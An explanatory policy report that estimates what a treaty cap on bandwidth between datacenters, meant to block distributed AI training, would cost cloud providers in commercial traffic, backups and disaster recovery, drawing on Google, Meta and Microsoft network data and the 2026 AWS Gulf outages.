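# What a cap on bandwidth between datacenters would cost cloud providers, and whether commercial uses could be exempted

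## What a cap on links between datacenters would limit

A link cap is a legal limit on how fast data may move between two datacenters at different locations. It comes from proposals for international agreements to restrict the training of very large AI models, and it is meant to stop several datacenters from training one model together. But the same fibers also carry ordinary commercial traffic, including backups, copies of live databases, web pages and video on their way to users, queries to AI services, and old files being moved to cheaper storage. A cap would slow that traffic too. The cap's level and scope would affect both what cloud providers lose and whether a law could exempt their traffic without letting a training run use the same bandwidth.

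### Sites, links and synchronization

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft group nearby datacenters into regions and offer each region to customers as a single location. Inter-site links are the fiber connections between datacenters at different sites, as opposed to the cabling inside one site. Their capacity is measured in bits per second. A gigabit per second (Gbps) is a billion bits per second, and a terabit per second (Tbps) is a trillion. A byte is eight bits.

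AI work runs on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Very fast networks connect them within a site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt datacenter, part of a 1-gigawatt cluster, whose operator gave each GPU 100 gigabytes per second (800 Gbps) of network bandwidth.

Such networks are needed because of how training works. A large run uses thousands of accelerators at once, commonly divided into groups that each have their own copy of the model and their own share of the training text. After processing a batch of text, each group has a gradient, which contains one number for every parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that parameter needs. The groups then average their gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way and the copies stay identical.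 This exchange, called synchronization, moves a lot of data because the gradient is about as large as the model.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the traffic for training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each group must send about 810 gigabytes per batch and receive the same amount. A batch took 6.2 seconds, so the exchange needs 131 gigabytes per second each way, or roughly 1 Tbps. Inference, the work of answering users with a finished model, needs far less because only text goes in and out. They estimated 85 kilobytes per second for a group of 128 accelerators, about 1.5 million times less. The inference figure is rough because they scaled it up from a 16-GPU test, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. Training methods that synchronize only occasionally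 narrow the gap.

Synchronization between sites becomes a legal problem when a treaty's rules depend on the computing power in one place. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators to be in a declared, monitored facility. A developer can stay below such a threshold by splitting the chips among several sites and joining the sites with fiber. This can be done at great scale, at least on paper. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a study that sketched 23 large datacenters working as one, with 4,800 km of fiber between them and a power draw of 10 gigawatts.

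*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes the worst-case assumption that training across distant datacenters loses very little efficiency, and concludes that governance must then cover small datacenters as well as large ones. A drafter who would rather leave small datacenters alone can instead cap the bandwidth between datacenters.

### From fixed sets of chips to traffic limits

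The idea of limiting bandwidth began with groups of chips much smaller than a datacenter. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, wrote a report on technical conditions under which AI chips could be exempted from export controls. One mechanism they proposed was the "fixed set", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as a preconfigured set of chips with limited bandwidth to the outside. A buyer could use the set but could not easily connect many sets into a training cluster. The 2025 paper also notes that accelerators in large clusters fail so often that operators must keep replacing them, which conflicts with keeping the set fixed.

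*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses much the same mechanism, which would leave traffic among pre-authorized chips unrestricted and drastically limit their traffic with anything else. It leaves the right limit to further research and warns that the mechanism could unintentionally harm other workloads.

Scher and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, moved the limit from the chip to the networking equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. They suggest pods of about 128 accelerators, with the usual 400 Gbps or so inside each pod and only 1 megabit per second (Mbps) to anything outside. Inspectors and security cameras would check the equipment. To set the outside limit, they supposed that low-communication training could make each exchange a hundred times smaller and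 exchanges a hundred times rarer, which would cut 131 gigabytes per second to 13.1 megabytes per second. They then set the limit at about a hundredth of that, 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mbps), which is just above what inference needs.

At that rate, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so they proposed a physical switch that periodically opens the full bandwidth, for example once every 48 hours. The first cap in this line of proposals with a worked-out number therefore needed an exemption for a legitimate bulk transfer.

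Two designs from 2026 take the idea further. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, published by MIRI's technical governance team, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) describe a working prototype they built on two machines with two GPUs each. Based on their measurements, they chose a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbps) between machines, or an alarm when more than 2 gigabytes cross in an hour. Loading a model also exceeded their limit. To address this, they suggest measuring total traffic over a longer period, allowing rare bursts, or passing the model through a server that the inspectors trust. They acknowledge that the prototype is easy to fool because it runs on software the operator controls.

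The other design, Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, makes the pod a single rack of 72 GPUs and allows it 1 Gbps (125 megabytes per second) in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds. The company based the cap on what inference needs. Including overhead, a rack answering text queries at full capacity needs about 5 or 6 megabytes per second, and one handling mostly images needs perhaps 30 to 60, so the cap is at least double the highest estimate. Per accelerator, it is nearly 2,000 times looser than Scher and Thiergart's suggestion, which suggests how unsettled the numbers are. The design also includes a router that sends each query to a random pod, to keep pods from passing intermediate results to one another. Lucid Computing has not yet built the system.

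All of these designs limit traffic around a small group of chips inside a datacenter, so their results do not carry over to a cap on traffic between whole sites. Much of the slowdown that Lucid Computing calculates comes from memory. In its example, a rack has between 1/36 and 1/71 of the memory needed to train a model ten times the size of today's largest, so the internal traffic of training has to cross the capped connection. A site with a few hundred racks can hold a complete copy of the model, do the heavy exchange on its own network, combine the results, and send a single update to the other sites. The size of that update depends on the model and hardly at all on the number of chips at the site. A cap between sites would therefore limit synchronization and little else in a training run, but it would also apply to all the commercial traffic that a cap inside a datacenter would not affect.

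Security researchers have proposed limiting uploads at the boundary of a whole datacenter to slow the theft of a model's parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures include controls of this kind. Scher and Thiergart point out that preventing theft and discouraging distributed training require different thresholds. If every exchange of gradients took ten hours, that might be enough to discourage a distributed training run, but it wouldn't stop a thief who needs only ten hours to copy the model.

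### No published figure for links between sites

No published treaty text or proposal appears to set a maximum data rate for links between datacenters. The closest is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which treats chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their separate chassis exceeds 25 Gbps, or if somebody has networked them to perform workloads together. The draft requires clusters above the 16-H100 threshold to be in a declared facility.

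The 25 Gbps threshold determines who must register, and registered operators may run faster links. Using slower links does not guarantee an exemption, because chips that work together count as one cluster at any speed. According to the draft, the threshold is 25 Gbps because that is faster than internet connections outside datacenters, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. The draft also bars owners of small unmonitored stockpiles of chips from networking them into a larger cluster, and this ban does not specify a link speed.

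Other works discuss the measure in general terms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators limit interconnect bandwidth or cluster size, and expects advances in distributed training to make these limits less effective. Rahman considers capping the bandwidth of AI computing sites but proposes no figure, and judges the measure likely ineffective because determined developers could evade it. Rahman's concern is small hidden groups of chips on ordinary internet connections. Fiber between registered cloud datacenters should be much easier to meter, but capping it would not restrict the hidden groups.

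### What a drafter has to decide

A cap must specify whether its rate is a hard limit, which holds at every moment, or an average over some period. A hard limit of 100 Gbps lets a little over a petabyte (a million gigabytes) across in a day, but only at a steady rate. A daily average of 100 Gbps allows the same total in any pattern, so an operator with a 10 Tbps fiber could send the whole day's allowance in about 14 minutes. That would allow a nightly backup, but also a training run that synchronizes a few times a day.

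How well a cap on speed can be enforced depends on the method. The monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built took a reading every 15 seconds, so an alarm based on speed could miss short bursts between readings, and they found alarms based on hourly volume more reliable. A hard speed limit built into the equipment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on readings.

The drafter also has to specify what the cap applies to. An operator could get around a cap on each fiber by laying more fibers, so the cap has to cover all traffic between two sites. Even then, a site's total allowance grows with the number of sites it connects to. In the 23-datacenter example, each site connects to 22 others, so at 100 Gbps per pair it could send out 2.2 Tbps in total. Two sites could then exchange far more than 100 Gbps by routing part of their traffic through the others. Capping each site's total outside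 traffic would prevent this, but that cap would also apply to every web page and video the site serves to the public.

Scher and Thiergart would ideally set separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, based on what the chips are supposed to be doing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin observe that loading a model is a one-way transfer, while synchronization goes both ways.

The effect of a cap also depends on which sites it covers. A cap on all datacenters would restrict storage and web hosting unrelated to AI. A cap only on sites with accelerators would spare these services, but many cloud regions contain both accelerators and ordinary servers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have countries avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers in declared facilities. If providers did separate the two, a cap only on accelerator sites would cost them much less.

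If the narrow version covers only links with accelerators at both ends, it would miss links to a site without accelerators, which could still collect updates from training sites, average them and send the result back. Scher and Thiergart assume an uncapped central server of this kind when they consider how someone might get around their own limit.

### Three reference caps

This section uses three illustrative caps because there is no official figure to test. Each is a hard limit on all traffic in each direction between one pair of sites. One petabyte is 8,000 trillion bits, so the time needed to transfer it is that number divided by the cap in bits per second.

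| Reference cap | Rate per pair of sites | Time to move one petabyte | Most data in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10 Tbps | about 13 minutes | 108 petabytes |
| Middle | 100 Gbps | about 22 hours | 1.08 petabytes |
| Tight | 1 Gbps | about 93 days | 10.8 terabytes |

Transfer time is proportional to the amount of data, so ten petabytes take ten times as long as one. These times are for a link with no other traffic and no overhead, so real transfers would be slower.

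Nobody has proposed these levels, but they span the range that the designs for single pods imply. For a site with 100,000 accelerators, Scher and Thiergart's allowance for each pod adds up to about 0.8 Gbps, close to the tight cap. Lucid Computing's adds up to about 1.4 Tbps, between the middle cap and the loose one. These totals are only arithmetic, since a site can combine its updates before sending them and would not need to divide its allowance among pods. The tight cap gives two entire datacenters about as much bandwidth as a good home internet connection, while the loose cap is high enough to carry the 1 Tbps that ordinary synchronization of Llama 3.1 405B requires.

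## How much commercial traffic crosses between datacenters today

The harm a cap would do depends on how much data already moves between datacenters. Large operators have written in detail about how their long-distance networks work, but much less about how much traffic those networks carry. Google has released one total, which can be used to estimate a rough rate per pair of sites. Meta has described what happened when demand on its network outgrew capacity, which is about the closest thing to a trial of a cap in the public record.

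### Separate networks for users and for machines

Google runs two long-distance networks, or backbones. *Lessons Learned from B4, Google's SDN WAN* (Mandal, 2015) describes B2, which carries traffic to and from the public internet, and B4, which connects Google's datacenters to one another. B4 already carried more traffic than B2 in 2015 and was growing faster. A YouTube video reaches the viewer over B2, but B4 has usually already carried a copy to a datacenter near them. A cap on links between datacenters would mainly affect B4.

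Facebook, now Meta, made a similar split about five years after Google. Until then a single network, the Classic Backbone, carried everything. According to Facebook's *Building Express Backbone*, copying of photos and video between datacenters was growing rapidly, and bursts of traffic between machines could disrupt user traffic. This internal traffic included moving pictures and videos into cold storage and copying data off-site in case of disaster, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook redesigns its network to adapt to east-west traffic*. The new Express Backbone started carrying traffic around 2015, and Meta now uses it for all traffic between its datacenters. The Classic Backbone still links datacenters to the places where Meta's network meets outside carriers.

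Google and Meta both sort the traffic on their internal backbones into classes and set an availability target for each class. The table combines Google's classes, from *B4 and After* (Hong, Mandal et al., 2018), with Meta's, from *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov et al., 2026).

| Operator | Class | What it carries | Availability target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SC4 | Search ads, web traffic, internet address lookups | 99.99% |
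| Google | SC3 | Email, the photo service | 99.95% |
| Google | SC2 | Copies of the ads database | 99.9% |
| Google | SC1 | Copies of the search index, logs | 99% |
| Google | SC0 | Bulk transfers | None |
| Meta | ICP | Essential traffic for running the infrastructure | 99.98% |
| Meta | Gold | User and business traffic that cannot wait | 99.97% |
| Meta | Silver | Most applications, by default | 99.95% |
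| Meta | Bronze | Bulk transfers | 99% |

Google counts a pair of sites as available in a given minute if packet loss stays below a threshold and the network provides the promised bandwidth. Over 30 days, a 99.99% availability target allows about four minutes of failure, and a 99% target allows about seven hours. Meta counts a minute as bad for a given pair of sites and traffic class when average packet loss exceeds 0.1%.

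B4, Google's network between datacenters, at first carried only data copying that could tolerate loss, such as copying the search index. Google later added email and search ads, so a cap low enough to restrict higher-priority traffic would affect services whose users notice problems within seconds.

The classes sort traffic by urgency, not content. Iqbal and colleagues give offline AI training and data archiving as typical uses of the bronze class. A law that exempted bronze traffic because it includes backups would also exempt any training traffic the operator had put there.

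### From Google's daily total to a rate per pair of sites

Google's most useful published number concerns Effingo, its internal service for copying files between clusters of servers. In *Effingo*, Nawrot and Morton (2023) give three reasons for the copying: copies in distant places protect against disk failures and natural disasters, copies near users load faster, and moving data from full clusters to emptier ones uses idle hardware.

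Google researchers presented a paper at SIGCOMM 2024, a networking conference, on Effingo, the company's data-copying service. GIXtools' *Google’s scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024* (2024) reports their figure of about 1.2 exabytes (1.2 billion gigabytes) a day, and mentions dozens of clusters and more than 10,000 users. Gary Illyes of Google gave an equivalent rate of 14 terabytes per second, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024). He said the data includes search ranking signals, indexes of web pages and media, and perhaps people's photos.

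Since 1.2 exabytes is 9.6 million trillion bits and a day has 86,400 seconds, the average rate is about 111 Tbps.

Part of this volume stays inside a site. Effingo copies data between clusters, and Google connects several clusters to a single B4 site, so a copy between clusters at the same site never uses an inter-site link. The public accounts of Effingo do not give the share of copies that stay local. B4's growth figures also include local traffic. Hong and colleagues report that B4's traffic grew a hundredfold in five years, but one of the main causes was new equipment that took over the traffic between clusters on the same campus.

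Converting 111 Tbps to a rate per pair of sites requires the number of sites. B4 had 33 in January 2018. Each can send to 32 others, which makes 1,056 pairs, counting each direction separately as the reference caps do. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, count 43 cloud regions, which makes 1,806 pairs. Neither number is quite right for 2024, but together they give a rough range.

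| Estimate | Assumptions | Average rate per pair, each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Half the volume leaves its site and spreads evenly over 43 regions | 31 Gbps |
| Even | All of it leaves and spreads evenly over 33 sites | 105 Gbps |
| Concentrated | All of it leaves, and the busiest tenth of pairs among 33 sites carry four-fifths of it | 840 Gbps on those pairs |

The four-fifths figure is an assumption, but some concentration is very likely. Nawrot and Morton explain that Effingo assigns a cost to every network link and looks for the cheapest set of links that reaches every destination. To put a file from the United States in several European clusters, it sends one copy across the Atlantic and makes the others from that copy. The total volume copied stays the same, but more of it travels between nearby sites.

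The loose cap is about twelve times the concentrated estimate. If all 1,056 pairs ran at the middle cap of 100 Gbps all day, they would carry 106 Tbps, slightly less than Effingo moves. In practice, busy pairs would hit the cap while quiet ones had unused capacity. At the tight cap, all the pairs together could carry about 1% of Effingo's volume.

These estimates probably understate Google's total because Effingo's volume covers file copies but not live traffic such as email, and because the network has kept growing. Koley and Singh report that Google's long-distance traffic grew tenfold from 2020 to 2025, or about 58% a year. If Effingo's volume grew at that rate, the even estimate would have reached about 260 Gbps by mid-2026.

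A drafter would also have to decide where to count the traffic. A B4 site connects directly to about six others, and data bound for anywhere else passes through intermediate sites. With 33 sites, that makes about 198 direct connections, counting each direction separately. Effingo's 111 Tbps would average 560 Gbps per connection if every copy crossed just one, and about 1.7 Tbps if the typical copy crossed three. Measuring traffic on the fiber would therefore give a figure several times higher than counting it by where data starts and ends. Either average would fit under the loose cap, but the middle cap would be much more restrictive if traffic were measured on the fiber.

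### What AI has added

Two Meta engineers, Jyotsna Sundaresan and Abhishek Gopalan, told the @Scale (2024) networking conference that Meta had assumed AI traffic would mostly stay inside datacenters. Instead, according to the abstract in @Scale's *AI Impact on Backbone*, traffic between them rose by 30 to 50% because AI needed many fresh copies of data, could not always run where the data was, and sometimes answered queries from another region. The abstract gives no period for the increase.

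According to ZenML's *Scaling AI Infrastructure*, a summary of the talk, Meta collects data in some regions, trains models in others, and serves users from still others, so the same data may cross the backbone more than once. Meta also saves checkpoints, which are copies of a training run's progress, to other regions in case a cluster fails. Answering queries still had a "somewhat modest" effect on backbone traffic.

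Some of this traffic was avoidable. By caching data and placing it better, Meta's engineers cut reads between regions to about two-thirds of what they would otherwise have been, according to ZenML. A cap would push every operator to look for similar reductions, so it would cost them less than the volume of blocked traffic suggests, at least at first.

Converge Digest's *Meta's Networking @Scale* reports that AI traffic demand on Meta's backbone had more than doubled every year since 2022, while capacity grew by about 30% a year. ZenML describes the doubling as growth in requests for GPUs, so exactly how fast the traffic grew is uncertain. Either way, Meta needed the capacity early enough that it brought expansion plans forward from 2028 to 2024.

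All of this is small next to the links that Meta is building to join AI clusters. In October 2025 Meta wrote that the connection between a single pair of sites on its new AI Backbone is twice the size of the global backbone it had built over ten years. Its GPU clusters had outgrown their campuses, so it looked for more sites nearby and joined them with new fiber. Each pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gbps, or 51.2 Tbps, which is five times the loose cap, and Meta adds as many pairs as it needs.

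The comparison is of capacity because Meta has not said how full the links are. It still shows why a cap should not be judged by the total bandwidth it would remove. Capping the AI Backbone would cost Meta a great deal, but the law would intend that cost, whereas any harm to backups and email would be a side effect.

Microsoft also has a separate network for AI. Its *Azure networking updates on security, reliability, and high availability*, written after the Ignite 2025 conference, describes a "dedicated AI WAN" (wide area network) connecting groups of GPUs in different datacenters and regions. If companies keep such networks physically separate, a regulator could cap them and leave the ordinary backbone alone. But the separation is far from complete. Meta's Express Backbone carries training data and checkpoints, and Koley and Singh say Google uses its long-distance network partly to spread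 AI workloads across campuses.

Microsoft's figures are also for capacity. It has more than 4 petabits per second (4,000 Tbps) of long-distance capacity. Converge Digest's *HOTI25 Microsoft Maps Out 100B AI Networking Fabric* reported more than 2 petabits earlier in 2025. Spread evenly over the 3,540 pairs among 60 regions, 4 petabits would be about 1.1 Tbps per pair in each direction. That is eleven times the middle cap, but it is a weak basis for estimating losses because operators build in spare capacity for failures and Microsoft does not say how much of the total belongs to its AI network. The figure of 18 petabits per second in the same post covers Microsoft's whole network.

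### What gives way first when bandwidth runs out

Iqbal and colleagues describe a capacity shortage on Meta's Express Backbone. AI workloads and ordinary growth raised demand faster than Meta could lay fiber and install equipment, which reduced the spare capacity that had absorbed failures and sudden bursts of traffic.

Meta's routers use strict priority, so when a link is full they send the higher classes of traffic and delay or drop the lower ones. Congestion fell mainly on bronze, the bulk traffic class, which missed its 99% target. The higher classes kept flowing most of the time, but with less protection. Between June 2021 and July 2022, situations where the next major failure could have cut into Meta's two highest classes increased tenfold. Engineers also could no longer easily take equipment offline for maintenance, which delayed the upgrades that would have relieved the shortage.

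Meta recovered partly by using its existing fiber better. The Express Backbone consists of eight parallel networks, and each used to receive an eighth of the traffic. In the paper's worked example, seven of them can carry 5 Tbps each, and the eighth, weakened by a fault, can carry only 3 Tbps. Together they could carry 38 Tbps, but an equal split overloads the weak network once total traffic passes 24 Tbps. Switching that network off raises the usable capacity to 35 Tbps. Meta's new system, introduced in January 2024, divides traffic in proportion to each network's capacity. In simulations, it reduced the shortfall for bronze traffic by 75%. After the system was introduced, bronze traffic met its target every month through September 2024.

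Moving traffic from a crowded path to an emptier one would not help under a cap, because the cap would apply to the total traffic between two sites. But the maintenance problem would mostly disappear, since an operator whose legal limit was far below its physical capacity could take half its fibers offline without losing any permitted bandwidth.

Meta's experience is good evidence that a mild shortage affects bulk copies first, then ordinary applications, and urgent traffic last. It is much weaker evidence about a severe shortage, because Meta was short of capacity at busy times and on some routes, while the tight cap would remove about 97 to 99% of Google's traffic even on the low and average estimates. Giving email priority over backups can protect it only while the email itself fits under the cap.

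### What operators keep secret

It is hard to say whether the email would fit, because the companies leave out the necessary numbers. Hong and colleagues plot B4's growth relative to its lowest level, without giving absolute volumes. Iqbal and colleagues publish a target for each of Meta's traffic classes but not how much traffic each one carries. A drafter can therefore learn that the bronze class would suffer first, but not whether it makes up a tenth of the traffic or most of it.

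ESnet, the US Department of Energy's network for research laboratories, already publishes such data for its busiest pairs of sites. ESnet carried 1.77 exabytes in 2024, which Effingo would move in about a day and a half. One large flow took 37.5 petabytes of physics data from the University of Chicago to a network hub in Indiana, an average of 9.5 Gbps over the year. That is more than nine times the tight cap and about a tenth of the middle one. Companies would have more reason than ESnet to object to publishing, because competitors could work out from their traffic where they plan to expand.

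The companies have these measurements or could easily collect them. Google counts the bytes that enter B4 from its clusters and compares the bandwidth its services need with the bandwidth it has approved for them. Meta checks packet loss every minute for each pair of regions and each traffic class. Before setting a cap, a regulator could ask companies for a year of traffic data, broken down by pair of sites and by class. The data would replace most of the assumptions behind the estimates above and show how much other companies differ from Google and Meta. Those two run very large consumer services, and a provider that mainly rents servers to businesses may copy much less data between its sites, or copy it at other times.

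### Commercial flows against the three caps

Averages understate how often a hard cap would limit traffic. Mandal described B4's traffic as bursty, without the smooth daily cycle of user traffic. A pair of sites that averages 60 Gbps could spend hours above 100 Gbps. This should be less of a problem for Effingo than for most services, because its designers aimed for steady bandwidth use rather than the fastest possible copies.

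Single customers can also exceed the middle cap. Google Cloud describes moving one customer's media archive out of Amazon's S3 storage at 240 Gbps, or about 100 terabytes an hour. Google also sells private connections to its cloud in blocks of 3.2 Tbps. Koley and Singh calculate that such a block moves a petabyte in 0.7 hours, and argue that the faster transfer keeps expensive AI chips from sitting idle. Microsoft sells smaller connections. Its Azure VPN gateways, which link an office or datacenter to its cloud over an encrypted connection, handle up to 20 Gbps each. It also planned to offer private ExpressRoute ports of 400 Gbps from 2026. A cap would apply to these products whenever the customer was connecting from a datacenter.

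The table lists one measured rate, three estimates and several capacities. A capacity is the most a connection can carry, not its usual load. The last row is an AI link, included for comparison.

| Flow, in one direction | Rate | Loose cap (10 Tbps) | Middle cap (100 Gbps) | Tight cap (1 Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure VPN gateway (capacity) | 20 Gbps | 0.2% of the cap | 20% of the cap | 20 times the cap |
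| Effingo per pair, low estimate | 31 Gbps | 0.3% of the cap | 31% of the cap | 31 times the cap |
| Effingo per pair, even estimate | 105 Gbps | 1% of the cap | Just over the cap | 105 times the cap |
| One customer's media archive (measured) | 240 Gbps | 2.4% of the cap | 2.4 times the cap | 240 times the cap |
| Azure ExpressRoute port (capacity) | 400 Gbps | 4% of the cap | 4 times the cap | 400 times the cap |
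| Effingo on busy pairs, concentrated estimate | 840 Gbps | 8% of the cap | 8.4 times the cap | 840 times the cap |
| Google private connection, one block (capacity) | 3.2 Tbps | 32% of the cap | 32 times the cap | 3,200 times the cap |
| One fiber pair in Meta's AI Backbone (capacity) | 51.2 Tbps | 5.1 times the cap | 512 times the cap | 51,200 times the cap |

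## Disaster recovery

When a network runs short of capacity, bulk copies are affected first, and many of them are backups. A link cap would leave existing backups in place, but they could fall out of date, and after a disaster the operator might take weeks or years to move them to where they are needed.

### Recovery objectives and the traffic they create

Organizations that plan for disasters usually set two targets for each system. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that the organization accepts losing. If an online shop sets it at 15 minutes, it accepts that a disaster may erase the last 15 minutes of orders. The recovery time objective is the longest the organization accepts waiting before the system runs again, which might be four hours for the same shop. A system can have one strict target and one loose one. A records archive may be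 allowed to stay offline for a week but not to lose any records, while a search engine can lose a day of its index but needs to be back within minutes.

The main site continuously sends its changes to the backup site. Any changes that have not arrived when the main site fails are lost, so the replication delay determines whether the operator meets its recovery point objective.

To restore a service after a disaster, the operator may have to send data from the backup site to wherever the service will run next, and the transfer counts toward the recovery time. The operator can avoid this transfer by keeping servers ready at the backup site and redirecting users there, but then it has to pay for machines that mostly sit idle.

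The operator also has to rebuild the second copy, because the backup is now the only one. Neither objective covers this step. The service may seem normal to users during the rebuild, but a second disaster before it finishes could destroy all the data.

### How a backlog grows

For the backup to stay current, the link must carry at least the average rate at which the data changes. Call the rate of change R and the bandwidth available for backup C. If C is smaller than R, changes wait in a queue. After t days the site has produced R × t of changes and the link has carried only C × t, so the newest change at the backup site dates from day t × C/R. A disaster at that moment destroys everything since then:

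lost work = t × (1 − C/R)

With half the necessary bandwidth, a disaster after 10 days loses 5 days of work, and a disaster after 100 days loses 50. The replication delay grows for as long as the shortage lasts, so it will eventually exceed any fixed recovery point objective if the shortage continues.

The formula assumes that the operator sends changes in the order they occur. The operator could instead send the most important changes first, which would keep a small part of the backup current but let the rest fall even further behind.

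A link also needs some bandwidth beyond the average rate at which data changes. Data changes faster at some hours than at others, and a backlog can build up during the busy ones. The link can clear that backlog only with its spare bandwidth, C − R, so the time to catch up is the backlog divided by C − R. A link with very little to spare may take weeks to recover from a one-day interruption.

### A 50-petabyte site at the three caps

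Suppose a site stores 50 petabytes and 1% of it changes each day. Suppose also that the backup starts out complete and nothing else uses the link. Copying the changes then means sending 500 terabytes a day, an average of 46 Gbps.

| | Loose cap (10 Tbps) | Middle cap (100 Gbps) | Tight cap (1 Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate of change, compared with the cap | 0.5% of the cap | 46% of the cap | 46 times the cap |
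| Backlog after 30 days | None | None | 14.7 petabytes |
| Work lost in a disaster on day 30 | No growing delay | No growing delay | 29.4 days |
| Restoring all 50 petabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 12.7 years |
| Rebuilding the second copy while data keeps changing | 11 hours | 62 to 86 days | Never finishes |

Disaster recovery for a site like this would hardly change under the loose cap. The backup would stay current, and a full restoration would take less than half a day, assuming the storage at both ends can keep up with the link.

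The middle cap is harder to judge. It leaves more than half the link free on average, but if all 500 terabytes of changes occur in an eight-hour working day, they arrive at 139 Gbps, and 140 terabytes are still waiting to be sent when the day ends. A disaster then would destroy the last 2.2 hours of work, which is far too much for a company that accepts losing only 15 minutes. The backlog clears about three hours after the working day ends. If other traffic took up 60 Gbps of the link, the backup would have only 40 Gbps, and the potential loss would grow by more than three hours every day.

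The middle cap would affect restoration much more than routine copying, because restoration moves the whole store while routine copying moves 1% of it a day. A full restoration would take 46 days, longer than most businesses could wait. An operator could restore its most important systems first, at 45 terabytes an hour, or hold backups at several sites and restore from all of them at once, since the cap applies to each pair of sites separately. It could also keep standby servers next to the backup. These options exist today, but the cap would force many more customers to pay for them.

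The time to rebuild depends on whether the site's changes add new data or overwrite old data. If every change adds data, the link has to carry 50 petabytes plus another half a petabyte for each day of copying, which takes 86 days. If the changes instead overwrite old data evenly across the store, the operator needs to resend only those that affect parts it has already copied, and finishes in 62 days. Either way, the site has only one complete copy of its data for two to three months.

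At the tight cap, the link carries 10.8 terabytes a day, about 2% of the operator's daily changes. The backup falls another 23.5 hours behind each day, so a disaster could erase nearly all changes made since the cap took effect. Compression would help, but it would have to shrink the changes 46-fold for the backup to keep up.

Sending the data by van would work better than using the capped link. The day's 500 terabytes fit on 21 hard disks of 24 terabytes each, and a link cap does not apply to shipped disks. A daily delivery could limit the potential loss to a day or two of work, depending on the distance and the time needed to write and read the disks. Shipping therefore limits the damage from a tight cap, at least for operators willing to organize it, but it cannot replace the link for a system that may lose only minutes of work.

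### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf datacenters

In March 2026, early in the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes as physically distinct datacenters meant to back each other up if one has a fire or a power failure. Customers who also want a copy outside the region have to arrange it themselves.

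The incident log on AWS's status page (AWS 2026) shows how this protection failed. On March 1, objects struck one of the three zones in the UAE and started a fire, and the fire department cut the power. The S3 storage service kept working normally because AWS designed it to survive losing an entire zone. About 17 hours after the first alert, a second zone also lost power. S3 requests began failing at high rates, and customers could no longer start new servers anywhere in the region. AWS told customers to carry out their disaster recovery plans and restore from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

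On the first day AWS expected recovery within hours, on the second it said at least a day, and at the end of April it said several months. On September 15 it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, according to AWS, most customers in both regions had moved before the losses became permanent.

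These customers had saved their data in two ways. Some restored from backups that were already abroad. Others copied data out after the first strikes, while they could still reach it, so they needed bandwidth at short notice. In Bahrain, one zone failed on March 2, and AWS soon urged customers to copy their data to another region. A second zone failed in April, at least 30 days after the first, and the region went offline. AWS reports that most customers had moved by then.

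In 30 days, a link between one Bahrain site and one European site could carry 3.2 exabytes at the loose cap, 32 petabytes at the middle cap and 324 terabytes at the tight cap. An operator evacuating the 50-petabyte site from the example above would finish easily at the loose cap, but would save only about two-thirds of its data at the middle cap and less than 1% at the tight cap. Spreading the data over several destinations would multiply these amounts, but even with ten destinations the operator would save only about 6% at the tight cap.

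Companies in the UAE had less warning. In the 17 hours between the two alerts, the middle cap would let 765 terabytes leave a site, and the tight cap would let out less than 8. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* reports that Careem, a Dubai-based company, restored its services overnight by shifting to other AWS regions. Under the tight cap, only 5.4 terabytes could leave in a 12-hour night, and Careem would have to share that capacity with every other customer using the same route.

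A law could let operators exceed the cap in an emergency, which would help with evacuation and restoration. It would not save changes that were still waiting to be copied to another datacenter when the drones hit. The exemption might also start late, since AWS first described the strike as a localized power issue, and nearly five hours passed before it mentioned that anything had hit the building.

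The strikes also show that distance matters when one cause can damage several nearby sites. In the Gulf, the copies in distant regions were the ones that survived. A cap could exempt the short links between zones, which carry much of the everyday copying, but it would still slow copying between regions. If it also applied to zones at different locations, it would slow the copying that let S3 survive the loss of the first zone.

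### The Daejeon fire

South Korea's government lost a large amount of data in September 2025 even though no cap limited the bandwidth between its datacenters. On September 26, a fire struck the Daejeon datacenter of the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for government agencies. The fire destroyed the G-Drive, a shared drive where officials kept their working files, and there was no backup. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that about 858 terabytes were lost and that the drive had 125,000 active users, which works out to roughly 7 gigabytes per user. The ministry in charge believed that final reports had survived, because a separate document system held the papers that officials had submitted for approval.

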